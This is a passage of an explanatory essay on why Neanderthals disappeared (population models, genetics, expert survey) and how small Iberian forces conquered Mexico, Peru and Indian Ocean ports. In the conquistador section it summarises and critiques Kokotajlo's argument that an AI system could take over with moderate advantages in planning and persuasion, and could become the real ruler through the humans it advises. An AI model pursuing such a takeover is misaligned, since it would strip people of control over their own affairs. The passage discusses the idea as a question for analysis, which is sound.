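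This is good evidence against a large gap in ability, though it can't rule out a small one. Villa and Roebroeks leave out modern humans after 40,000 years ago, who soon produced far more art and specialised tools. Leaving them out is fair if the question is inborn ability, because knowledge can build up without any change in minds. But if modern humans' advantage lay in building up knowledge faster, it would show most clearly in the excluded period. Their example of small stone blades is also hard to interpret. Neanderthals at Combe Grenal in France knew how to make them, but the blades and the stones they came from make up only about 5% of the tools in the relevant layers, whereas later modern humans made them in large numbers. Villa and Roebroeks attribute this to habit, since both groups had the skill, but it could also reflect a difference in population or in how well people learned from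 one another.

Simple tools don't reliably indicate low intelligence, as the small toolkit of the Aboriginal Tasmanians shows. Modern humans lived in the eastern Mediterranean between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago with tools much like those of Neanderthals. The only human fossils known from the region for the next 30,000 years or so are Neanderthal. The record is patchy, so some modern humans may have stayed. If they did disappear, then whatever later helped modern humans spread was either missing then or not enough by itself.

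### How much a small difference could matter

Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 reconstruction, accepts that the gap may have been tiny and that interbreeding with a larger population helped to absorb the Neanderthals. But in *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (Cottier, 2026), he says that even a small average difference could matter over many generations.

The arithmetic supports him if the difference affected survival or births. If the modern human population had grown 1% faster per generation than the Neanderthal population, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would have risen more than sevenfold after 200 generations, or 4,000 years at 20 years each. With an advantage of 0.1%, it would have risen by only 22%. Nobody knows how large an advantage, if any, a cognitive gap of 0.14 standard deviations would produce. Schoenemann and colleagues doubt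 that the gap would have been enough, because the Neanderthals disappeared fairly quickly once modern humans arrived.

Neanderthals could also have offset a gap this small with slightly larger groups or more contact between groups. In Henrich's model of how people copy skills, raising every learner's result by 0.14 standard deviations helps about as much as having 20% more learners. But Neanderthals' low genetic diversity suggests that they lived in small populations.

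## Whether numbers decided the replacement of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals may have disappeared simply because there were too few of them. Since 2016, researchers have published several models in which modern humans replace Neanderthals without being innately more intelligent. In some of these models, modern humans' only advantage is that more of them keep arriving.

### How many people there were

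Geneticists can estimate a population's effective size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity. It is usually well below the head count, partly because some people have many children and others none. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, cite an effective size of 3,000 to 3,900 for Neanderthals from about 400,000 years ago until shortly before they disappeared. Estimates of the Neanderthal head count range from 5,000 to 70,000.

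*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) reports effective population sizes of 5,000 to 30,000 for modern humans in Eurasia, while other estimates range from tens of thousands of people into the millions. Judged by effective size alone, modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by between 1.3 and 10 to one. Researchers mostly agree that modern humans were the larger group but have little idea by how much. Some archaeologists think that much of Africa also had few people at the time.

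In 2011 Paul Mellars and Jennifer French compared the number of sites in south-western France, their areas, and the density of stone tools and animal bones in them. They estimated that the population grew about tenfold between the last Neanderthals and the early modern humans. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, put the increase at two to ten times in many places. But these figures compare Neanderthals with the people who came after them. The first modern humans to reach a valley were probably outnumbered there, so any advantage in numbers lay in the larger population they came from.

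### A contest without an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman built a neutral model, in which neither group has any advantage and the outcome follows from chance, migration and starting numbers. It tracks bands of hunter-gatherers instead of individuals, and works like this:

1. Europe and the Levant have room for a fixed number of bands, all of them Neanderthal at the start. Africa has room for its own fixed number, all modern human.
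2. At each step, one band dies out. Chance alone decides which.
3. A copy of another band from the same region, also chosen at random, takes over the empty territory.
4. Occasionally an offshoot of an African band arrives in Europe and becomes one more candidate for the empty territory. If chance favours another candidate, the newcomers die out.
5. The steps repeat until one of the two groups is gone.

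Suppose that Europe has room for 100 bands and that newcomers arrive every ten steps on average. Each arriving band has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the empty territory, so one settles about every 1,000 steps. Since all bands are equally good, the descendants of a settled band have about a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over the whole region. A band whose descendants will take over therefore settles about once every 100,000 steps. Nearly all arriving bands fail to take over, but more keep arriving, so one eventually does.

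If the Neanderthals died out, no outside population could replace them, whereas migrants from Africa could replace modern human groups that failed. Imagine two equally skilled gamblers who play for coins until one is broke. If someone gives one of them another coin whenever he runs out, that gambler will eventually win, even if he loses heavily at first.

As long as migration runs only one way, this outcome is certain whatever the sizes of the two populations. If the African population were small, it would only take longer. Citing the model as proof that numbers won is therefore a little misleading, because in its main version the direction of migration determines which population wins.

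Numbers matter much more if Neanderthals could also migrate into Africa. If every band is equally likely to send out migrants, a region with twice as many bands sends out twice as many migrants. Those migrants also enter a population half the size, where a single lineage is twice as likely to take over. The two effects multiply, so the odds in favour of the larger group are roughly the square of the ratio between the two groups' sizes. With twice as many bands, modern humans would win about 80% of the time. If they had ten times as many, each Neanderthal band would have to send out migrants about 100 times as often to give Neanderthals an equal chance.

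Chance tends to outweigh an advantage smaller than about one divided by the population size, so among a few hundred people even a 1% advantage may have little effect. Kolodny and Feldman conclude that the Neanderthals would probably have disappeared even with a slight advantage over modern humans.

### Whether chance was fast enough

Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017) reported that in most of the simulations, Neanderthals died out within 12,000 years of modern humans' arrival. But the model counts only how many times territories change hands, so converting that count into years requires guessing how long a band usually kept its territory.

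Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the two groups had lived alongside each other for 12,000 years and asked whether chance could have replaced the Neanderthals in that time. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, they would reject the neutral model only if the band in a given territory was replaced less than once in about 500 years. That rate, equivalent to 24 replacements in 12,000 years, seems easy to reach. It means replacing 5% of bands in each 25-year generation, and traditional societies replace between 2% and 30% of groups in the same period. However, those societies are mostly settled farmers in much larger groups.

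This result depends heavily on the assumed length of the overlap and number of bands. If the overlap lasted only 5,000 years, territories would have to change hands about every 200 years to fit in the same 24 changes. The number of changes needed also rises roughly in proportion to the number of bands. With 500 bands and a 5,000-year overlap, each territory would have to change hands about every 40 years, which is well outside the range for traditional societies. Kolodny and Feldman kept the number of bands low for their larger population estimates by assuming larger groups, such as 50,000 people in groups of 500. Chance is therefore a believable explanation if the Neanderthals were few or the overlap was long, but much less believable if they were numerous and disappeared quickly.

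Geography matters less than one might expect. In a second version of the model, bands live in rows and only neighbours can take an empty territory. With 100 bands, each territory typically changed hands 28 times before the Neanderthals were gone, but only three or four of those changes were between the two groups. Most bands lived far from the frontier, so bands of their own kind replaced them, and their members might never have met anyone from the other group.

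### Populations that die out by themselves

Some researchers try to explain the extinction without modern humans. Vaesen and colleagues used birth and death rates from living hunter-gatherers to simulate Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years. They tested whether three common problems of small populations could have caused the extinction: inbreeding, runs of bad luck, and a shortage of partners and helpers.

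Inbreeding turned out to be a weak explanation. At the levels of harmful genes that people carry today, only populations of 50 were at risk of extinction, and their risk was modest. If the Neanderthals had lived in a hundred isolated bands of 50, inbreeding would have had to wipe out every band despite that modest risk.

The shortage of partners and helpers, which ecologists call an Allee effect, did much more damage. The model expresses it as

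share of women giving birth each year = ⅓ × N / (N + A)

where N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. With no Allee effect, a third of women give birth each year, or one birth every three years per woman. In a population of 1,000, an A of 301 lowers the share to about a quarter, and the population always died out. A birth every four years is nothing unusual, since the averages among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

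But nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or modern humans. An A of 301 would reduce births by less than half a percent in a population of 70,000, so this explanation works only if the Neanderthals were also few or widely scattered. Ordinary birth intervals also don't show that a shortage of people caused them.

In *Living on the edge*, Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues (2019) modelled a population of 70,000 that neither grew nor shrank. When they lowered births among women under 21 by 2.7%, the population typically fell below 5,000, the point at which they counted it as extinct, in roughly 10,000 years. Lowering infant survival by 0.4% had much the same effect. Such small changes were enough mainly because the starting population was only just replacing itself, and a decline of less than 0.03% a year takes a population from 70,000 to 5,000 in 10,000 years. The model also leaves out any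 recovery, though the survivors of such a decline would have had more game per person and might have raised more children. It does show that an extinction can be too gradual for anyone alive at the time to notice.

None of these models easily explains why the Neanderthals disappeared when they did. Their population had been small for more than 300,000 years, through several ice ages, yet they disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that the newcomers could have split Neanderthals into smaller and more isolated groups without competing with them for food. That would explain the timing, but it would also make modern humans part of the cause.

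### Culture, food and interbreeding

Other models give modern humans an advantage. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki combined a standard model of competing species with a measure of culture. In their model, culture and population increase each other, much as in Kremer's loop. A small group of modern humans could then displace a larger local population of Neanderthals if it arrived with enough of a cultural lead. The two groups could have equal inborn ability and differ only in how far their culture and population had already grown. Displacement was easiest when populations grew faster than culture changed, because the Neanderthals then had little time to catch up.

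Axel Timmermann's 2020 model added a map of the changing ice-age climate. In it, the Neanderthals disappeared at about the right time and in about the right places only when modern humans were considerably better at using scarce food. Abrupt swings in climate mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction as a whole. This seems to contradict the neutral model, but Timmermann tracked average population densities, which exclude the possibility that a few bands spread by luck, so modern humans needed an advantage to replace the Neanderthals in his model.

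Amadei and colleagues propose that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children with them. Neither group has an advantage, but the modern human population is so large that it never runs out of migrants. If newcomers make up 1% of a community in each generation, the Neanderthal share of its ancestry is multiplied by 0.99 each time and falls to about 2% after 400 generations, or 10,000 years. With a third as many newcomers, this takes about 30,000 years. Amadei and colleagues also estimate that an almost complete replacement would take 10,000 to 30,000 years.

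All of these models end with the Neanderthals' disappearance, so the disappearance itself doesn't favor any one of them. They differ in what archaeologists and geneticists should find from the period when the replacement was under way.

| Model | Main assumption | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Kolodny and Feldman | Equal ability, with repeated migration out of Africa | Modern humans gained ground in Eurasia, lost it and came back |
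| Vaesen and colleagues | Too few births where people were scarce | Neanderthals vanished from places that modern humans had not reached |
| Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki | Culture and population increase each other | Modern humans had a clear cultural lead before they spread |
| Timmermann | Modern humans used scarce food better | They lived more densely on the same land from the start |
| Amadei and colleagues | Regular interbreeding in Neanderthal communities | Late Neanderthals had more and more modern human ancestry |

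Some evidence supports the first of these findings. Neanderthals acquired DNA from modern humans about 100,000 years ago, and the early modern humans of the Levant may later have disappeared. A group with a strong and constant advantage should not have disappeared from the region, although Neanderthals could have coped better in cold periods.

### New evidence from DNA

Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered DNA from 27 sets of remains in Belgium and France, all less than about 52,500 years old. One female from Goyet cave in Belgium yielded a high-quality genome, and 19 of the remains yielded at least some DNA from the cell nucleus. Several bones came from the same person, and Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026) reports at least 11 individuals.

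A child of close relatives inherits long identical stretches of DNA from both parents. Neanderthals from the Altai Mountains had many of these stretches. The Goyet female and a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had no more than expected without recent inbreeding. BBC Science Focus' *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* reported almost no mating between close relatives among 27 individuals, but the direct test for this needs a high-quality genome, and there was only one new genome of that quality.

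Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found no close relatives among the individuals they could compare. This is limited evidence of a large community, because nobody knows whether these people ever lived together. The bones at Goyet show signs of cannibalism and come from people who had not grown up locally.

Harmful mutations did not increase significantly between early and late Neanderthals, and genetic diversity did not fall. This is good evidence against a slow genetic decline, and it fits Vaesen and colleagues' finding that inbreeding alone was unlikely to cause extinction. But the Goyet female's genetic diversity was far below that of people today. Her population was well connected by Neanderthal standards, but it could still have been small. Bossoms Mesa told ScienceAlert that the results "do not rule out the possibility of demographic vulnerability".

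The findings are stronger evidence against the absorption model. If modern humans joining a Neanderthal community made up 1% of it each generation, about a third of the community's ancestry would be modern human after 1,000 years. Yet Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in any of the ten late Neanderthals they tested, although modern humans had reached north-western Europe by about 47,000 years ago. All 13 modern human genomes sequenced from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal ancestry, perhaps because the children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans. Modern humans were not accumulating in these ten Neanderthals' communities, but absorption could still have happened through such children or in other regions.

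### Two collapses

Another 2026 study, *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues), did find a fall in population shortly before the Neanderthals disappeared. It used mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Of the 22 late Neanderthals with suitable sequences, 20 belonged to a single lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Around that time, during a cold period, Neanderthal sites had become concentrated in southern France. The survivors' descendants then spread across Europe again, from Spain to the Caucasus. Effective population size fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago.

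This can be compatible with the finding that diversity did not fall, because nuclear DNA loses diversity slowly. A population with an effective size of 500 loses only about 0.1% of its genetic diversity per generation, so 2,500 years at that size would remove only about 10%. The Goyet female may also have died too early to show any loss. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues date her to 45,000 years ago, before the decline began, while Fotiadou and colleagues cite a date of 43,000 to 42,000 years ago for the same bone. However, mitochondrial DNA is passed on as a single unit, so it gives only one family tree, and population estimates from a single tree are rough.

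If both collapses were real, Neanderthals lost much of their range about 65,000 years ago and refilled it, then declined again some 20,000 years later and did not recover. The most obvious difference is that the second time, modern humans were there to take the empty land. This counts against the idea that small numbers alone were fatal. It fits the neutral model, in which whoever lives nearby refills an empty territory, but it also fits the idea that modern humans were better at something. The climate also differed between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modern humans' presence.

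Simulations by Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues at the University of Cantabria, published in *Science Advances* in November 2026, also suggest that the expansion of modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) reports this conclusion and a second one, that links between Neanderthal groups had helped them survive changes in their environment. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, by Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), similarly compares the two species' spatial resilience, which is the ability of a population to survive shocks because of where its groups live and how they are connected. A band that loses its hunters in a bad winter can recover if it has friendly neighbours, so two populations of equal size can have very different chances of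 survival.

### What specialists believe

For *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (2021), Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 6, how much each of 11 factors had contributed to the disappearance of the Neanderthals. They analysed 216 responses. The last column gives the standard deviation, which is larger when respondents disagree more.

| Factor | Average score | Spread |
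|---|---|---|
| Population size | 4.44 | 1.36 |
| Climate | 3.20 | 1.72 |
| Social advantages of modern humans | 3.19 | 1.83 |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 | 1.59 |
| Random fluctuations | 3.03 | 1.54 |
| Epidemics | 2.76 | 1.72 |
| Allee effects | 2.74 | 1.60 |
| Economic advantages | 2.63 | 1.80 |
| Technological advantages | 2.60 | 1.88 |
| Cognitive advantages | 2.19 | 1.81 |
| Bodily advantages | 1.51 | 1.56 |

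Respondents rated population size highest by a clear margin, and they disagreed about it least. Cognitive advantages came second to last, with an average rating of 2.19, but the spread of 1.81 means some respondents must have rated them highly. The answers did not depend noticeably on respondents' views about equality or the moral status of animals, although some archaeologists had suspected that such views drove the debate.

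About 29% of the researchers whom Vaesen and colleagues emailed took part, and others joined through Twitter. The survey dates from 2020, so inbreeding might score lower now. The questionnaire also treated the factors as separate, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants to credit numbers over intelligence. A respondent could give population size a 6 while believing that better tools had made the modern human population larger.

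### Where the numbers came from

Kolodny and Feldman assume that Africa had more people and that some of them kept migrating north. Their model explains what could have happened after that, but not why one group had enough people to keep migrating.

One possible reason is that the ancestors of modern humans had more habitable land. Africa is large and had no ice sheets, while the Neanderthals lived in a part of the world that repeatedly froze. Fotiadou and colleagues estimate that the area with a climate suitable for Neanderthals shrank over time, with low points around 65,000 years ago and at the time they died out. If land is the main reason, modern humans won largely because their ancestors happened to live in a better place.

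Modern humans may also have outnumbered Neanderthals because they raised the land's carrying capacity, which is the largest population it can feed given its inhabitants' way of life. If they lived two to ten times as densely as Neanderthals in the same French valleys, Africa's size can't explain the difference, and they must have got more out of the land through better tools, wider sharing or something else. But these density estimates are uncertain. A population that made more tools per person would look larger to archaeologists, and much of the increase may have come after the Neanderthals had gone.

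Kolodny and Feldman think that many of the new tools and art resulted from the expansion instead of causing it. Moving into new country and meeting strangers gives people new problems and new ideas. In Siberia, East Asia and Australia, the full set of new tools and art appeared only 10,000 to 20,000 years later, so people evidently could spread over much of the world without it. This is strong evidence against the idea that modern humans needed these particular inventions, but they could still have had less visible advantages, such as warmer clothes or allies in the next valley.

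Modern humans could have had an advantage in Africa even if they and the Neanderthals competed on equal terms in Europe. In the version of the neutral model with migration both ways, the odds in favour of modern humans grow with roughly the square of their numerical lead. If better tools had let Africa feed 40% more bands, those odds would have about doubled. Archaeologists who compared bands in Europe would still find that neither kind was better at holding its territory, and the neutral model would fit the European record, because the advantage would have acted entirely through numbers.

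The order of events could help show which cause came first. If modern humans already had a much larger population 100,000 years ago, when both groups in the Levant made similar tools, land is more likely to be the first cause. If their population grew only after new tools or wider networks spread, the tools or networks were probably the first cause. Current population estimates are too rough to show which happened. Even if tools came first, this would not show that modern humans were more intelligent.

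## How small Iberian forces defeated far larger powers

In the early 1500s, small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese defeated states with far more people. This looks like the opposite of the Neanderthals' disappearance, because the smaller group won. We also have dates, names and rough head counts for these conquests, which nobody has for the Neanderthals. Both sides had much the same inborn ability, so the victories must have come from something else, such as weapons, experience, disease or politics. However, many popular accounts understate the size of the winning side because they leave out the Indigenous armies that fought alongside the Europeans.

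### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 450 men. Most of central Mexico then paid tribute to the Aztec empire, whose ruling people, the Mexica, lived in the island city of Tenochtitlan. *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig, 2016) recounts that Cortés marched inland in August with about 300 Spaniards, some 50 Indigenous warriors and 200 porters. In September he entered Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and the Tlaxcalans fought him. The history website HistoryNet estimates that his porters could have carried enough ammunition for only 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. He had lost more than 45 men and nearly run out of food by the time the Tlaxcalans offered him an alliance.

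The Mexica let Cortés into Tenochtitlan that November, and at some point he took their ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had ignored, sent troops to bring him back. Cortés defeated them on the coast and won most of them over. Meanwhile, the Spaniards he had left in the city massacred Mexica at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned with about 1,300 Spaniards but had to flee on the night of 30 June, losing more than 860 of them. The Tlaxcalans took in the survivors. Smallpox reached the Valley of Mexico in October. The following May, three armies attacked Tenochtitlan, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 Indigenous soldiers, and the last Mexica ruler surrendered on 13 August 1521.

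Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire had about 10 million people, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas*, but an epidemic and a civil war between two royal brothers had weakened it. Pizarro arranged to meet the winner, Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby, and ambushed his retinue. He took Atahualpa hostage and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Within about a year the Spaniards and their local allies held the capital, Cuzco. They ruled through another royal, Manco Inca, until he rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and resistance continued until 1572.

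Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 European soldiers in the Indian Ocean. Portugal wanted to control the sea trade between Asia and Europe by holding the main ports rather than conquering whole empires. Albuquerque captured Goa in India in 1510, lost it within months and retook it that November. In 1511 he took Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, with about 1,200 men against a garrison that contemporaries put at 20,000. He failed to take Aden in 1513, but secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. He also had local help from Timoji, a Hindu privateer who urged him to attack Goa and supplied men.

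| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | About 450 at first, 900 at the siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 60,000 to 200,000 at the siege | Thousands, in shifting alliances | Hundreds at some ports |
| Opponents | 80,000 to 300,000 at the siege | Tens of thousands | Often many times the attackers |
| Epidemic | From October 1520 | Before Pizarro's arrival | No important role |
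| Outcome | Empire overthrown | Empire overthrown | Several ports held |

The larger figures are rough, and many of them come from conquistadors, who had reason to exaggerate because they hoped for rewards from the Spanish crown.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who studies risks from AI, argues in a post for the research group AI Impacts that technology explains only part of these victories. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had done similar things before.

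The outcome of the thought experiment depends on who the 500 warriors are. If they belonged to an isolated village, Kokotajlo is probably right. If they were Tlaxcalans, backed by Tlaxcala's whole army, they might have done at least as well as the Spaniards, until their gunpowder ran out.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly. It can do so even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, has only moderate advantages in technology and cunning, knows little about the place it is attacking and fights among itself. Cortés, for example, fought the troops who came to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war during its conquest.

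He thinks this makes it more plausible that an AI system could take over without godlike technology. It might need only to be somewhat better than its opponents at planning, persuasion and using existing tools. He also imagines one human faction defeating another by following the advice of AI systems, which end up as the real rulers.

Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. He attributes the conquistadors' cunning mostly to experience, but no AI system would have experience of taking over the world, so he supposes that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. That may be true, but the conquests can't test it, because the peoples involved were equally intelligent.

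### Steel, horses and ships

In central Mexican battles, both armies usually fought in lines with similar weapons, and the larger army won by outflanking the smaller one. Spanish crossbows, early muskets and light cannon could break up the middle of a line, but according to HistoryNet, the Spaniards were too few to exploit the gap. The Tlaxcalans had plenty of soldiers but no good way to make a gap. Once the two were allies, the Spaniards could break the Mexica line and the Tlaxcalans could pour through. The Tlaxcalans also dressed some Spaniards as Indigenous soldiers and hid them in their ranks until the enemy had committed to an attack. As with Lewontin's wall, it makes little sense to ask which side contributed more.

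The Spaniards had a large but uneven advantage in weapons. Obsidian blades were sharper than steel ones, and two Tlaxcalans reportedly cut off horses' heads with single strokes, but obsidian broke easily. Many Spaniards came to prefer the local quilted cotton armour to their own. Kokotajlo read a long history of both American conquests and, in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, ranked horses as the most important technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought ships might rank higher for Mexico, although they mattered little in Peru's battles.

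Ships are a strong explanation for the Spanish victory in Mexico. Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, and defenders in canoes could attack soldiers on its causeways. Cortés had 13 sailing ships built, each about 42 feet long, and used them to protect the causeways and stop food and water from reaching the city. But he relied on the Tlaxcalans to carry the parts overland to the lake, as the American Historical Association's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* describes.

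Ships mattered even more to Albuquerque, since some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. A strong fleet could carry his whole force to one harbour and take it away again if the attack failed, as it did at Aden. An inland ruler might have a hundred times as many soldiers but be unable to get most of them to the port in time. Control of the sea was therefore enough to take ports, but it helped much less in conquering the country behind them.

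Some historians give technology more credit than Kokotajlo does. Camilla Townsend, in a 2003 article reproduced on the website Hall of Maat, argues that Europeans' technological advantage meant they would eventually conquer the Aztecs, though Cortés came close to disaster several times. She notes that Europeans later defeated larger numbers in many other parts of the Americas. Her argument is compatible with Cortés's near-defeat at Tlaxcala, because it allows for a later expedition succeeding if his had failed. It is harder to reconcile with Kokotajlo's view that the technological advantage was modest.

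### Smallpox and its timing

Another common explanation is disease. PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* gives Spanish weapons and tactics a role but attributes most of the destruction to epidemics of European diseases, to which people in the Americas had no previous exposure. Readers of Kokotajlo's post raised this objection. He added a caveat that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books.

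Kokotajlo's best reply is that smallpox came too late to explain how Cortés gained his main ally, Tlaxcala, or reached Tenochtitlan. The disease took three to five months to travel the 300 miles from the coast to the capital, according to *Rhetorical exaggeration vs. evidence*, and arrived after the Mexica had driven Cortés out. By then he had been allied with Tlaxcala for a year. In a later discussion, Kokotajlo added that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard.

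Historians disagree about how deadly this epidemic was. Hassig says it killed about 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year. Francis Brooks called it "a mild attack of smallpox", but *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest* (McCaa 1994) disputes his conclusion. Even a 40% death rate would not have decided the war just by reducing numbers. If the epidemic had cut the armies on both sides from 100,000 soldiers to 60,000, neither side would have gained an advantage, and 900 Spaniards without allies would still have faced 60,000 enemies.

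Smallpox probably did more damage by killing leaders. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahua, died of it in early December 1520 after only a few months in power. The empire relied on subject cities believing that its ruler would punish disobedience, and Hassig thinks the next ruler, Cuauhtemoc, had no time to reassert control before the Spaniards returned. Even if the new ruler was about as capable as the old one, as Kokotajlo thinks, he still needed time to show his subjects that he could enforce his demands.

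Kokotajlo also argues that Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. This argument relies on Cortés's claim that he seized Moctezuma within days of entering the city, which Townsend finds hard to believe. Around 500 Spaniards were living among some 250,000 people who supplied all their food, and Cortés needed a story in which Moctezuma had accepted Spanish rule before rebelling. She finds good evidence for an arrest only in April 1520, when rival Spanish troops landed. If she is right, the months before the epidemic are much weaker evidence that a few hundred people could govern an empire.

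In Peru, the epidemic is widely thought to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which left two of his other sons to fight over the throne. Kokotajlo says that Pizarro would have had just as good a chance if the population had been smaller and a civil war had happened for some other reason. But if disease caused the civil war, Pizarro would have had much less of an opportunity without it.

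His other reply is that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. This shows that a small European force could take well-defended ports without an epidemic, but not that it could have overthrown an empire without one. A supporter of the disease explanation could point out that the two conquests that involved epidemics brought down empires, while Albuquerque's produced a chain of ports. That comparison isn't a fair test for either side, because Albuquerque was not trying to overthrow the large states of India.

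Disease may have mattered more after the conquests than during them. *Smallpox and catastrophe* describes the Mexican epidemics of 1545–46 and 1577–79 as more severe than the one in 1520. Each epidemic made it harder for Indigenous states to recover or to drive the Spaniards out. Disease could therefore have been important to lasting Spanish dominance even if Cortés would have taken Tenochtitlan without it.

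### Allies with their own plans

*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquests. Dyck says that for most of five centuries, scholars asked how a small group of Spaniards could defeat huge armies. Recent historians instead ask how various groups came together and what each of them wanted. The title refers to William Prescott, the nineteenth-century historian whose account Kokotajlo used to check his predictions. Prescott made a few European men the main actors, which makes their victory look more surprising than it was.

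Matthew Restall, who wrote *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), is an influential critic of the story that small Spanish forces defeated far larger powers. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), he says that less than 1% of the attackers at Tenochtitlan were Spaniards. Most were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Mexica, and most of those Nahuas had been subjects of the Aztec empire. Cortés's muster of April 1521, which *New Perspectives on the Conquest of Mexico* quotes, totals about 900 horsemen, crossbowmen, gunners and foot soldiers. With 60,000 to 75,000 allies in the three armies, the Spaniards would be slightly more than 1% of a large besieging force.

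The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join. The Aztecs had surrounded them and taken away their allies one by one, and HistoryNet suggests they might have held out only another two decades. Killing Cortés would not have changed that. Two of Tlaxcala's rulers were also competing for power, and the one who favoured peace gained when the other failed to destroy the Spaniards quickly. Hassig considers the alliance a Tlaxcalan initiative, although Cortés later described it as his own victory. Hassig also thinks Indigenous leaders commanded the large armies. This would explain why Cortés returned to the valley in the season when local armies normally fought, after avoiding it when he had fewer allies.

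When the Tlaxcalans helped to install a worse ruler, they had little reason to expect the much more direct control that Spain was beginning to impose. As the archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), a dominant city in central Mexico usually demanded tribute but left local rulers and religions in place. The Tlaxcalans also did better than most. For the rest of the century they negotiated a degree of self-government as an "Indian Republic", and they joined Spanish campaigns as far away as Central America.

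Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler exploited the Spaniards' divisions and came to dominate the region. For a while, several leaders did something close to this, and a historian writing in 1522 might reasonably have called the fall of Tenochtitlan a Tlaxcalan victory. Tlaxcala had used the Spaniards to destroy its main enemy, and Ixtlilxochitl, a contender for the throne of Tetzcoco, the empire's second city, had joined them against his rivals. Restall says that when Tenochtitlan fell, only about a thousand Spaniards were present, and Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were the states best placed to dominate the region.

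Historians of Peru have fewer sources, but the pattern is similar. Alan Covey, whose book Dyck reviews, emphasises the Andean soldiers who fought for Spanish factions. Thousands of Cañari warriors accompanied one Spanish commander in what is now Ecuador. Inca forces also adapted by capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder, so the Spaniards' technological lead began to shrink within a few years.

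### Experience and reinforcements

Europeans could learn from earlier conquests more easily than their opponents could. Spaniards had fought in the Canary Islands and the Caribbean before they reached Mexico, and the Portuguese had spent decades raiding and building forts along the African coast. Pizarro consulted Cortés before going to Peru. The Incas apparently knew nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro past their defences, came unarmed to the meeting with him, and kept obeying Atahualpa after Pizarro captured him. They would probably have made fewer of these mistakes if they had known how Cortés captured Moctezuma.

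This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's view that diplomatic experience mattered. However, that experience is accumulated knowledge, which the Iberians had because stories travelled on their ships along with soldiers. The Mexica also gathered information. Kokotajlo was surprised by how well they tracked Cortés from his first arrival, although they never quite learned to use pikes against cavalry.

Ships also brought reinforcements. Cortés escaped from Tenochtitlan with fewer than 500 Spaniards and had about 900 by the following April, so at least 400 must have been newcomers. By HistoryNet's estimate, later landings multiplied the Spanish force perhaps eightfold over the whole war, and about half of the Spaniards survived it. Neither Spain nor Portugal sent anything like its full strength, but these reinforcements count against Kokotajlo's claim that the three conquests took place more or less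 without support from home.

As in Kolodny and Feldman's model of the Neanderthals, only one side could get replacements from outside. If the Mexica had killed every Spaniard in June 1520, another expedition could have come from Cuba, but no Mexica expedition could have gone to Spain. That makes Townsend's claim about the eventual outcome more plausible, but Cortés's success weaker evidence of what an isolated group of 500 could do.

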